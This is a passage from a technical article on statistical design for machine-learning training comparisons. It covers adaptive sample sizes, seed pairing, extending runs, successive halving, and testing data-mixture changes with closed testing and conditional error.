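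After four pairs, B has won three. Under the original plan, the developer can now reject only if B wins all four remaining pairs, so the conditional error is 1/16, or 0.0625. The developer may replace those four pairs with ten new ones and reject if B wins at least eight of them. The probability of this by chance alone is 56/1,024, or about 0.055, which is below the limit of 0.0625.

The error rate stays at 0.035 or below for the same reason as in a trial. After four wins in four, the conditional error would have been 5/16, and after two wins or fewer it would have been zero. The average is

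(1/16)·(5/16) + (4/16)·(1/16) = 9/256

The table shows other second stages the developer could choose after three wins in four. The last column assumes that B really wins 80 per cent of pairs.

| New pairs | Wins needed | Chance of rejection if the recipes are equal | Chance of rejection if B wins 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (original plan) | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.0625 | 0.58 |
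| 10 | 8 | 0.055 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.059 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.058 | 0.91 |

Twelve pairs give less power than ten. Nine or more wins in twelve would happen by chance 7.3 per cent of the time, just over the limit, so the developer must require ten wins. With so few units, it helps to check several sample sizes before choosing one.

A poor start is also harder to recover from than in a large trial. If B wins two or fewer of the first four pairs, the conditional error is zero, and this happens 18 per cent of the time even when B wins 80 per cent of pairs in the long run. A developer who wants to keep a chance of a significant result after such a start can choose a combination test beforehand. Fisher's product rule at α = 0.025 would leave a conditional error of 0.0055 after two wins in four.

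Counting wins ignores their size. The developer can account for size by running a separate t-test on each stage and combining the p-values, but with three or four runs per stage, those p-values depend heavily on the scores being roughly normal.

### What a shared seed does

Giving both recipes the same seed reduces noise in the comparison only if seeds that raise one recipe's score tend to raise the other's. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tests the idea in an economic simulation, explains that without this correlation a paired comparison is about as precise as an unpaired one. Pairing seems to have helped in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, where the gain over the same-seed baseline varied by only 0.2 points across three seeds, less than half as much as the baseline's score did.

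Sharing a seed does not always help. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examined two ways of training an image model. The two methods' scores on individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the models shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. Counting wins has the right error rate in both cases.

Some training runs diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and does not recover. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), this happened to two of four runs that differed only in their seed. The developer needs a rule for such runs before training starts. Counting a diverged run as a defeat for its recipe keeps the test valid. Replacing it with a run from a new seed favors unstable recipes, because the comparison then covers only runs that converged.

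Adding seeds doesn't fix an unfair comparison either. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) in a widely used baseline recipe for a 100-million-parameter model. A new method that beats the untuned baseline may well do so with every seed, even if it has no advantage over a tuned one.

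### Choosing the number of seeds as results arrive

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) developed a group sequential test for training runs in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Of 18 papers at a 2022 conference that used a common set of simulated robots, 11 used three to five runs per algorithm, and only three used more than ten.

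The developer first fixes the number of runs per batch, N, and the maximum number of looks, K. After each batch, AdaStop adds up the differences between the two algorithms' scores so far. A permutation test then exchanges the algorithms' labels within each batch to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Each look may use up to α/K of the error rate, plus whatever earlier looks left unused. If the difference is large enough, the test rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise the developer trains another N models with each algorithm. When there are more than two algorithms, AdaStop tests the largest difference first and controls the family-wise error rate.

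Mathieu and colleagues tried the test on published scores for two algorithms, SAC and TD3. With batches of four runs per algorithm and at most five looks at the data, it detected the difference 82 per cent of the time and used about 12 runs of each algorithm on average. Ordinary tests needed 15 runs of each for 80 per cent power. The saving is modest, and a comparison that doesn't stop early uses all 20 runs of each.

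The exact guarantee covers the null hypothesis that the two algorithms have the same distribution of scores. Developers usually care about the average score, and for averages the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. Simulations tested AdaStop on algorithms with equal averages, using five looks of five runs each and a nominal error rate of 0.05. It rejected up to about 10 per cent of the time when one algorithm's scores fell into two equal clusters, and up to 20 per cent when one algorithm did much better in a tenth of its runs and slightly worse in the rest. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs per algorithm (N·K ≥ 30), most of which won't be needed if the comparison is easy.

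### How much runs vary

The number of seeds a developer needs depends on the task as well as the model. Knopov and Shvai compared 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on one language task, 0.5 on a second and 6.1 on a third. To have 80 per cent power to show that two methods perform within one point of each other, a developer would need about five runs per method on each of the first two tasks and 636 on the third.

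Larger models can also vary between runs. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 pretraining datasets, with three seeds per dataset at the largest size, one billion parameters. For some datasets, accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs on most tasks. With a standard deviation of 2 points and unpaired seeds, detecting a true difference of 1 point between two datasets at the 0.025 level with 80 per cent power takes about 63 runs per dataset, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16.

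Few language-model developers can pay for that. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for distributed pretraining, trained each configuration with one seed and used the saved compute for tuning. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that also used a single run per method. Its own main experiments used three seeds. One variant of the method was worse than the baseline with every seed at all three token budgets, while another was better with some seeds and worse with others at two of the budgets. Even three seeds that agree are weak evidence, because if two recipes were equally good, a given one would still win on all three seeds in one comparison out of eight.

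A developer can use less compute to find out which benchmarks are noisy, by checking how much a single run's score varies between its last few checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks on which these models disagreed most were also those on which a single model's score varied most between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). But the checkpoints all belong to one run, so 30 of them don't count as 30 units.

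A developer can also run a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai recommend four to six runs per method, but warn that a pilot often underestimates the noise. They tested this on 1,000 small image models that differed only in their seed. When they used a five-run pilot to set the size of the main experiment, power was 66 per cent instead of the intended 80, partly because most pilots missed the few seeds that gave very poor models. Using an upper confidence limit for the noise restored power to 80 per cent but raised the average number of runs, counting both methods and the pilot, from 34 to 50.

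Knopov and Shvai leave the pilot runs out of the final test, because reusing them would make the number of runs depend on data already in the test. For a claim that one recipe is better, a combination test can include the pilot runs despite this dependence. The pilot is the first stage, and its results can be used to choose the number of new seeds in the second.

### What small models can predict

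Small models are tempting for extra runs because they need little compute. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a run with 150 million parameters uses about 2 per cent as much as one with a billion. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of data recipes in which the recipe that did better in small models also did better on average across three large runs. It was about 80 per cent at 150 million parameters. Eight methods of extrapolating a trend from several small sizes did no better than using a single small size with the same compute.

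Heineman and colleagues later improved on this by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which raised decision accuracy from 77.0 to 83.7 per cent for the average of 30 benchmarks. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), rankings of data recipes from small models trained at standard learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with rankings from large models. Much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same 25 recipes to test whether developers can rank data without running the benchmarks on the small models.

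An 80 per cent decision accuracy is an average over many pairs of recipes, some far apart and easy to rank, so it does not imply a 20 per cent Type I error rate. It is a poor guide to how often small models would show a convincing lead for a recipe that is no better at full size. More seeds at 150 million parameters make the ranking at that size more certain, but they don't make it more certain that the ranking holds for large models. A combination test with small models in the first stage and large ones in the second would test the joint null hypothesis that B is no better at either size. To support a claim about large models alone, the developer can choose the recipe with small runs and then test it on large ones at the full α.

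### Extending the same runs

Training existing runs for longer may look like a second stage, but the models keep whatever luck they had in the first. Suppose B has won three of the first four pairs at 100 billion tokens. Instead of training four new pairs, the developer continues the same eight models to 200 billion tokens and counts the wins again as if the pairs were new. If the recipes are equal and each pair keeps its leader with probability 0.9, following this procedure after every interim result gives an overall error rate of 0.077, more than twice the planned 0.035. (Survival trials have the same problem when patients from the first stage are still alive in the second.)

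The extension may also change the hypothesis, because the better recipe can depend on the number of training tokens. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. They measured training length in multiples of the standard Chinchilla guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. The optimizer Muon was consistently best at the shorter lengths, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times the guideline.

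Even if the developer meant to test the recipes at 200 billion tokens all along, the conditional error at the halfway point is hard to calculate. In a drug trial, the patients still to come are independent of the early ones, which fixes the relation between the interim and final scores. In training, the final difference between two recipes depends on the interim difference in a way that the developer has to estimate. If the two z-scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and both average zero under the null hypothesis, then

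A = 1 − Φ( (1.96 − ρ·z₁) / √(1−ρ²) )

An interim score of 1.8 gives a conditional error of 0.11 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.22 if ρ is 0.9. A few runs are not enough to tell those two values of ρ apart.

The assumption that both scores average zero may also be wrong. Recipe B might learn faster at first and finish level with A, in which case the null hypothesis is true at 200 billion tokens even though B is ahead at 100 billion. If that early advantage raises the expected interim z-score by 1.5, and ρ is 0.9, the true conditional error rate after an interim score of 1.8 is about 0.00005. A developer who assumed no early advantage would calculate it as 0.22 and test new runs at that level.

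The calculation therefore needs a model of learning curves, and existing models are useful but not reliable enough. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fitted the curve L₀ + A·D^(−γ), where D is the number of tokens and A is a fitted constant, to losses up to 120 billion tokens and used it to predict the loss at 200 billion. The prediction was close for three learning rates and poor for a fourth, which was too low for the model. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses the shape of small models' curves to extrapolate larger runs in progress, but its fits cover only one type of learning-rate schedule.

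Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 real training runs. Given the first 20 per cent of a run, its settings and its code, the best language model predicted the rest of a loss curve with 66 per cent less error than repeating the last value. A curve-fitting method that used only the curve's earlier values reduced the error by 62 per cent. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 43 and 13 per cent respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. The accuracy of the curve forecasts shows that much of a run's final result is settled early, so its later tokens are not fresh evidence. But a conditional error calculation requires the probability of a false rejection to within about a percentage point, which these forecasts don't provide.

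### Schedules that need to know the end

The learning-rate schedule determines whether a developer can extend a run without distorting the comparison. Training usually begins with a short warmup, in which the learning rate rises to its peak. The rate must then fall for the model to reach its best loss.

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve to a minimum at a planned final step. At the halfway point the rate is still high, so the checkpoint is worse than a model whose schedule was designed to end there. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, show this by comparing one long cosine run with a series of shorter runs, each tuned for its own length. A developer who extends a finished cosine run has to raise the rate again, because it is already near its minimum.

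A warmup–stable–decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, for example over the last 10 per cent. To extend a finished run from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the developer goes back to the checkpoint at 90 billion, continues at the constant rate to 180 billion, and then lowers the rate over the last 20 billion. This discards the training on the original run's last 10 billion tokens, equal to 5 per cent of the final budget. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that this kind of schedule matches a well-tuned cosine schedule. The team behind the LLM-jp-4 language models chose a warmup–stable–decay schedule because their final token budget might change (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

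Meterez and colleagues avoid the final decay. They keep the learning rate constant, or lower it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps taken, and average the model's parameters over a window that grows with the length of the run. A single such run stayed close to the separately tuned cosine runs, up to 32 times the Chinchilla budget for a 150-million-parameter model and up to 16 times for a 300-million-parameter one.

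These schedules let a developer compare recipes fairly at more than one budget, but they do not remove the dependence between an early checkpoint and a later one from the same run.

The schedule also affects how reliable an interim ranking is. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times while the learning rate falls, so they compare models only at the end. Rankings are steadier when the recipes are more alike. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), runs that differed in warmup length mostly kept their order through the decay, though the experiment used one small model and one seed. Heineman and colleagues found that a run's interim rank predicts its final rank better when its recent checkpoints are averaged.

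### Valid ways to use a longer budget

If the developer knows at the start that two token budgets matter, the plan can divide the error rate between them. With eight pairs, the developer could claim success at 100 billion tokens only if B wins all eight, and otherwise continue every run to 200 billion and require at least seven wins. The chance of any false rejection is at most 1/256 + 9/256, or about 0.039, however closely the results at the two budgets are related.

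If the look comes partway through training, the developer can keep a fixed end point for the old runs and add new ones. Suppose four pairs were due to stop at 100 billion tokens. They are scored there, whatever the interim curves looked like, and only those scores enter the first p-value. New pairs, trained with new seeds to the same budget, supply the second. If B wins three of the four old pairs, the first p-value is 5/16, and Fisher's product at α = 0.025 leaves a conditional error of 0.012. B would then have to win at least nine of ten new pairs. The developer may extend the old runs for other purposes, but their later scores don't count, because choosing a new end point after seeing the curves would allow the developer to stop when B happens to be ahead.

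A permutation test can account for an extension rule written as code. Suppose a program extends all 16 runs to 200 billion tokens if their average loss is still falling faster than a set rate. The program does not use the recipe labels, so swapping the two labels within a pair would not have changed its decision. A test that compares B's average lead with its values under all 256 possible combinations of swaps therefore remains valid. The test needs at least six pairs to reach the 0.025 level, because the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 1/32.

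The permutation test becomes impractical if the rule depends on which recipe is ahead. Some of the relabelled results would have led to a different decision, so the statistician would need scores at a budget that the runs never reached or passed without a proper learning-rate decay. The test is even less practical when a developer decides by judgement, because nobody can rerun that judgement on relabelled data. The null hypothesis also requires the recipes to produce the same learning curves throughout, so the guarantee does not cover a recipe that learns faster at first and finishes level.

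For an extension that nobody planned, a fresh comparison is usually the best choice. The developer uses everything learned from the old runs to choose a recipe and a token budget, then trains new pairs to that budget and tests them at the full α. A significant result at the 0.025 level requires at least six pairs (12 complete runs), and with only six, B must win every one. This takes a lot of compute, but it needs no model of learning curves and tests the hypothesis the developer now cares about.

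### Deciding which runs to continue

Most decisions to stop or extend a run don't need a significance test. A developer with 16 candidate settings and a limited budget wants a good model, and wrongly dropping the second-best setting may do very little harm.

Successive halving is a standard method for choosing which training runs to extend. The developer divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, the developer trains the remaining candidates for equal time and then drops the worse half. With 16 candidates there are four rounds, and the winner receives 15/64 of the total budget, compared with 4/64 if all 16 had trained equally long.

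Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proved that the method returns the candidate with the lowest eventual loss if the budget is large enough. For n candidates with eventual losses ν₁ < ν₂ ≤ … ≤ νₙ, it is enough that the budget exceeds

2·⌈log₂ n⌉ · ( n + Σ τ((νᵢ − ν₁)/2) )

where the sum runs over every candidate except the best, and τ(x) is the training time after which every candidate's loss stays within x of its eventual value. Close candidates therefore need long training, as do candidates that converge slowly. *Hyperband* (2016) builds on this result and shows that a smaller budget can be enough for a candidate close to the best.

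This guarantee doesn't involve α or a null hypothesis. It holds if the budget exceeds a threshold that depends on τ, but nobody knows τ while the runs are under way. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that a developer who doesn't know how fast the losses converge can never verify that a candidate is the best, or rule out that a poor one would have become the best with more training. Each candidate is also a single run, so part of the winner's lead may be due to its seed.

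Learning-curve forecasts can reduce the training needed for such decisions. In the pretraining sweeps that Zhao and colleagues studied, continuing the one run per sweep that a language model's forecast favoured came very close to the best final loss, and used 33 to 43 per cent less training than keeping the current leaders would have needed. They also trained runs that differed in a code change that took effect only after the first 20 per cent of training. The early leader finished ahead in 46 per cent of pairs, while two language models that read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs correctly.

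A developer can use any of these methods to choose a recipe, but needs runs with new seeds to claim that it is better than another. Similarly, a prompt chosen by search has to be tested on new questions.

### One large run

The largest models usually get one training run per recipe, which gives no estimate of how much the result would have changed with another seed. If two recipes are equally good and each is run once, recipe B will still come out ahead half the time. Testing the two finished models on more questions supports conclusions about those models but not about the recipes, though a customer or safety evaluator often only wants to know about the models.

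The developer needs an estimate of the noise from elsewhere to draw any conclusion about the recipes. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a lead of 1.4 points between two single runs is significant at the 0.025 level. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the lead must be 5.5 points. Smaller models can provide an estimate, but it may not apply to larger ones. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that validation loss became less noisy as models and token budgets grew, whereas *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* found that larger models were more likely to diverge on noisy data.

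A single run can support stronger claims about things that vary within it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fitted many experiments into one pretraining run, including experiments on memorisation, data poisoning and the learning of invented facts. Suppose a developer randomly picks 500 of 1,000 invented facts to put into the training data. The facts are then the units of replication, and comparing the model's answers on the two halves tests whether it learned from the facts it saw. The result applies to that model, and another run with a different seed would be needed to test whether it holds for the training recipe.

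## Changing the data mixture and dropping candidates

Developers change training data partway through in different ways, and the way they do it determines what they can still test. They may train many models on each of several fixed mixtures, then drop the weaker mixtures after seeing some results. They may let an algorithm adjust the influence of each data source while a model trains. Or they may look at a checkpoint and decide themselves what to change.

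### Dropping mixtures between runs

Suppose a developer plans to compare three new data mixtures with a default one. The developer will train 16 models on each of the four mixtures, using a different seed for every model and the same token budget for all of them. Each new mixture will be tested against the default, with the family-wise error rate (FWER) controlled at a one-sided α of 0.025. In earlier experiments, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point.

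After eight complete runs of each mixture, new mixtures 1, 2 and 3 lead the default by 0.75, 0.3 and −0.1 points. The standard error of each lead is 0.5, so the z-scores are 1.5, 0.6 and −0.2. The developer wants to drop mixtures 2 and 3 and spend the remaining runs on mixture 1 and the default.

By itself, mixture 1 has a conditional error of 0.102. Testing it at that level would ignore that the developer picked it as the best of three. If all four mixtures were equally good, a developer who always continued with the leader and tested it this way would make a false claim about 5.2 per cent of the time.

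Closed testing, a method from 1976, prevents this. For every possible set of mixtures, the developer tests the intersection hypothesis that no mixture in the set beats the default. Three mixtures make seven sets. The developer may claim that mixture 1 is better only after rejecting all four hypotheses that include it: {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}.

To see why this controls the FWER, suppose mixtures 2 and 3 are no better than the default. The developer can claim that either one is better only if they also reject the hypothesis for {2,3}. That hypothesis is true and its test has level α, so the developer rejects it at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The same argument works for any other set of true null hypotheses, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones are true.

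*Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* (Klinglmueller, Posch and Koenig, 2014) combines closed testing with conditional errors. The original plan tests each set of mixtures with the Bonferroni method, which divides α among the mixtures in the set and rejects the joint hypothesis if any mixture's p-value is no greater than its share. At the interim, the developer computes a partial conditional error for each mixture, which is the chance that its final p-value would still be no greater than its share. The formula is the usual one for a z-test, with t = 0.5 and the critical value that matches the mixture's share of α. With equal shares, that value is 1.960 for a set of one, 2.241 for two and 2.394 for all three. The sum of the partial errors in a set is the significance level for its second-stage test.

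| Mixtures in the set | Share of α for each | Level for the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.025 | 0.102 |
| {2} | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| {3} | 0.025 | 0.0015 |
| {1,2} | 0.0125 | 0.053 |
| {1,3} | 0.0125 | 0.048 |
| {2,3} | 0.0125 | 0.0055 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.0083 | 0.0325 |

New runs of mixture 1 and the default give a single p-value, which the developer can use to test all four hypotheses that include mixture 1. The strictest of their levels is 0.0325, so mixture 1 needs a second-stage z-score above 1.845. If the developer had continued with mixture 2 instead, the strictest level would have been 0.0055.

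Brannath and Fischer give a short argument that adding the partial errors is safe. Under the joint hypothesis that no mixture in a set beats the default, each partial error averages at most that mixture's share of α, so their sum averages at most α. If several mixtures do well, the sum can reach 1, and the developer can then reject the joint hypothesis at once. This holds whether the developer dropped a mixture for a low score or for another reason, such as a licensing problem with one of the data sources.

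Dropping two mixtures leaves 32 runs, 16 for mixture 1 and 16 for the default. Mixture 1 has to lead by 0.65 points on these new runs. If its true lead is 1 point, its chance of success is 84 per cent. A developer who ignored the first eight runs and tested the new ones at 0.025 would have an 81 per cent chance. The early runs add little here because a z-score of 1.5 is unremarkable for the best of three. If mixture 1 had a z-score of 2.5, its second-stage level would be 0.19.

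Most of the benefit comes from moving the runs. With only eight new runs of each, the chance of success would be 56 per cent. Klinglmueller and colleagues simulated a trial of two treatments and a control. Picking the better treatment halfway and reassigning the other treatment's patients also raised the chance of rejecting at least one null hypothesis, by 4 to 8 percentage points over the original plan.

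Other valid methods test mixture 1 at a lower significance level. The developer could keep the original test and count the dropped mixtures as failures, which gives a level of 0.0297. Another option is to adjust the first-stage p-value for three comparisons and combine it with the second-stage p-value by the inverse normal rule, which gives 0.0267. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* (Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch, 2025) compared the p-value combination method with the conditional error method in a large simulation study, and the conditional error method had more power in every scenario.

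### The shared default runs

All three comparisons use the same eight default runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every new mixture looks better than it is. With equal numbers of runs, the z-scores have a correlation of 0.5. The Bonferroni levels are valid whatever the correlation is, but they are slightly too strict. Dunnett's test accounts for the correlation and would raise the level for mixture 1 from 0.0325 to about 0.036.

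The default also needs new runs in the second stage, even though reusing its eight old runs would save compute. Part of mixture 1's early lead probably came from bad luck in those old runs, and comparing them with eight new runs of mixture 1 would count that luck again. If all the mixtures are equally good, the chance of a false rejection after these interim scores would be about 0.042, above the permitted 0.0325. The excess would be much larger if all three new mixtures had scored 1.5, because the most likely explanation would be that the default had scored low by chance. The permitted level would then be 0.089, and the actual chance of a false rejection about 0.39.

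### Adding a mixture

With closed testing, a developer can also add a mixture they thought of only after the interim look. *Adding experimental treatment arms to Multi-Arm Multi-Stage platform trials in progress* (2020) describes the procedure for adding a new treatment to a running trial.

Suppose the original plan had only one new mixture, with an interim score of 0.6, and the developer now adds a second. The second mixture has no interim data, so the hypothesis about it alone is tested at the full 0.025 level. The joint hypothesis that neither mixture beats the default is tested at the conditional error of the original test, which is 0.015. If the developer drops the first mixture, the second must pass both tests, so it must pass at 0.015. If the first mixture had scored 1.5, the joint level would be 0.102, and the second mixture would only have to pass at 0.025.

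The same calculation applies when a developer revises a mixture between runs, because the revised mixture is a new mixture. Pooling runs from both versions would test only whether at least one of them is better than the default.

These procedures require complete runs. If the developer checks the results when every model is half trained and then continues training only the leading candidate's models, those models belong to both stages. Judging data by half-trained models can also be misleading. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that a ranking of data sources by importance reversed when they used ten times as much data.

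### Algorithms that adjust the data's influence during a run

Some algorithms change the weights of data sources continually while a model trains. The treatment is then the rule for changing the weights, and each whole run is one unit. A drug trial might have doctors adjust each patient's dose by a written formula as blood pressure changes. The statistician would compare patients treated by the formula with patients on a fixed dose, and would not correct for the number of adjustments. An algorithm that updates the data weights 100,000 times needs no correction either, provided the developer fixes the rule and the length of the runs beforehand. But as with any training recipe, one run with the rule and one without it can't support a significance test.

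A recent example is LARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*. It leaves the proportions of the data alone and changes how strongly the model's errors on each source affect its parameters. Every source has a weight of 1 while the learning rate warms up. After that, the program keeps a running average of the loss ℓ on each source and of the source's share π of the tokens that count towards the loss. The weight of source i at the next step is

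w_i = (ℓ_i + ε)^(−1/2) / Σ_j π_j·(ℓ_j + ε)^(−1/2)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1.

Suppose general knowledge makes up seven-eighths of the tokens and has a loss of 2.4, while mathematics makes up the rest and has a loss of 0.45. The weights are then 0.86 for general knowledge and 1.98 for mathematics, so an error in mathematics counts 2.3 times as much as one in general knowledge. The square root comes from a simplified model in which the random noise in parameter updates grows with the square root of the loss. Li and colleagues use this model to motivate the rule and do not claim that language models follow it exactly.

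They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and compared LARE with equal weights on the same data. The table gives the gains in percentage points. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and mathematics, 120 billion tokens | 0.39 | 13.57 | 8.40 | – | – |
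| The same plus code, 120 billion tokens | 0.01 | 14.79 | 6.40 | 5.49 | 2.80 |
| The same plus code, 240 billion tokens | 0.83 | 17.06 | 9.00 | 6.71 | 5.60 |

Each score comes from a single run, but the gains in mathematics are still convincing because they are several times larger than the seed-to-seed differences other researchers have found in models this size, and they recur in all three comparisons. The MMLU gains are small enough to be noise. The HumanEval gain may also be noise, since 6.71 points on 164 problems is a difference of 11 problems.

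It is less clear that continual adjustment helps more than a good fixed weight. In a shorter experiment with 30 billion tokens, Li and colleagues also tried fixed weights. Counting mathematics twice as much as knowledge after the warmup gave scores of 32.27 on MMLU and 38.59 on GSM8K, compared with 32.24 and 39.80 for LARE and 31.40 and 27.67 for equal weights. A fixed weight favoring mathematics therefore achieved nearly all of LARE's improvement over equal weights. LARE's advantage is that it found a good setting in one run, without a search. To show that adjusting the weights is better than fixing them, a developer would need to compare it with a well-chosen fixed weight, using several runs of each.

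### Methods that choose a mixture before the run

Many data-mixing methods adapt the mixture before the large model is trained. DoReMi, an influential method from 2023, trains a small model while shifting weight towards the sources on which it lags furthest behind a reference model. It then averages the weights over that run and uses the result as a fixed mixture for a large model. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) computes weights from how similar the sources are to one another. It needed about a tenth of DoReMi's compute and can weight new sources without retraining the small model.

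Yuan and colleagues replace DoReMi's single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible mixtures, which makes the weights fluctuate less during the search. They searched with a one-million-parameter model, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. The larger model averaged 48.50 per cent on 13 benchmarks, compared with 48.22 for RegMix (which fits a formula to the results of many small models), 47.94 for DoReMi, and 45.75 for a mixture chosen by hand.

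The new method gained only 0.67 points over a model trained solely on Pile-CC, a collection of web text, which averaged 47.83. Its gain over the manual mixture looks more substantial. It led RegMix by 0.28 points. If averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, confirming a lead that small with 80 per cent power would take about 13 runs of each mixture. The saving in compute is easier to establish, because the search used less than 1 per cent of the compute RegMix needed.

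In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method used to choose the data mixture for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train about three small models per data source, each on a different mixture, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions. They then choose the mixture with the best predicted performance, subject to a limit on repeating scarce data. They also tested how large the small models must be. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, compared with 0.73 for models with one million parameters.

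Developers keep adding and revising datasets while they prepare a training run. After each change, Olmix keeps the relative proportions of the unaffected sources and recomputes the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this over five changes that ended with 64 sources. A billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture did 11.6 per cent better than one that used every source in proportion to its size. This was 95 per cent of the gain from recomputing the whole mixture after each change, and it took 74 per cent fewer small runs. The comparison with full recomputation is more informative, because using sources in proportion to their size is an easy baseline to beat.

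| Method | When it sets the weights | Search | Gain and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARE | During the run | None | 7.84 points over equal loss weights, on average over five benchmarks |
| Yuan and colleagues | Before the run | A model with one million parameters | 0.28 points over RegMix, 2.75 over manual weights |
| Olmix | Before the run | About three small models per source, fewer when it reuses proportions | 11.6% over proportions based on size |

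The unit of replication for these methods depends on the claim. If a developer claims that one mixture is better than another, each replicate is a new run on that mixture. If the developer claims that the method finds better mixtures, each replicate has to include a new search, because another search could end with different proportions. Ten final runs on the mixture from one search would show only that the search succeeded once.

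### Changing the mixture by judgement

In one documented case, SmolLM2's developers adjusted the proportions of its training data by hand at each stage of the run, after seeing how the model had scored. Most of the conclusions someone might draw from a run like this need more evidence.

A developer can still make a valid claim about the finished model by comparing it with another finished model on new questions, no matter how often people changed the data before training ended.

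The run can't show that the later mixture is better than the earlier one, because the final model was trained on both, in a particular order. To measure how much order can matter, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. The model trained on the mathematics last scored 36.62 on GSM8K and 29.45 on MMLU, while the one trained on it first scored 0.76 on GSM8K and 31.78 on MMLU.

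Comparing scores before and after a change to the data mixture does not show that the change helped, because the model would have kept learning anyway and some of the improvement may be a recovery from a score that was low by chance. Suppose a developer follows ten benchmarks, each of which fluctuates between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, and adds data to improve the one that has fallen furthest below its expected score. If all ten were really on track, that score was about 1.5 points too low by chance, and it will tend to recover by that much at the next checkpoint even if the new data do nothing.

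A control removes both problems. The developer continues training from the checkpoint with the old mixture as well as the new one. Several pairs of continuations, each with its own random data order, can test whether the change helps from that checkpoint on. Six pairs are again the fewest that can give significance at the 0.025 level. If the change came after 90 per cent of training, those 12 continuations would use as much compute as 1.2 full runs. The conclusion would apply only to that checkpoint, since all the continuations share its history. If a continuation prompted the test because it already looked promising, the developer must leave it out of the analysis.

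To make a claim about the recipe, the developer can write down the whole schedule, including when people changed the data, and treat it as fixed. The developer can then do new runs from the beginning and compare the schedule with a baseline at the full α. This tests the schedule the team ended up with. Testing the team's skill at making such decisions would require new judgements in every run.

Changes made for reasons unrelated to the interim results are somewhat easier to interpret. Marin's developers added higher-quality data when their main source was running low, so they were not reacting to an unlucky score and had no particular reason to expect the score to rebound. They would still need a control to measure the effect of the new data.

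### Choosing the target afterwards

A developer who changes the mixture may also be tempted to change the measure of success. If two recipes with no real difference between them are compared on ten independent benchmarks, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one benchmark will favour the new recipe at the 0.025 level. Scores on related benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this chance, but reporting only the best result is still misleading.

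Changing the proportions of a data mixture often improves one ability at the expense of another, so a developer who picks the target after seeing the results can usually find a real improvement. More runs can't solve this problem. In Li and colleagues' comparison of the two orders, either model can be called better, depending on whether the target is mathematics or general knowledge. It would be correct to reject the joint hypothesis that the new mixture improves neither ability, but almost any change to the data might pass that test.

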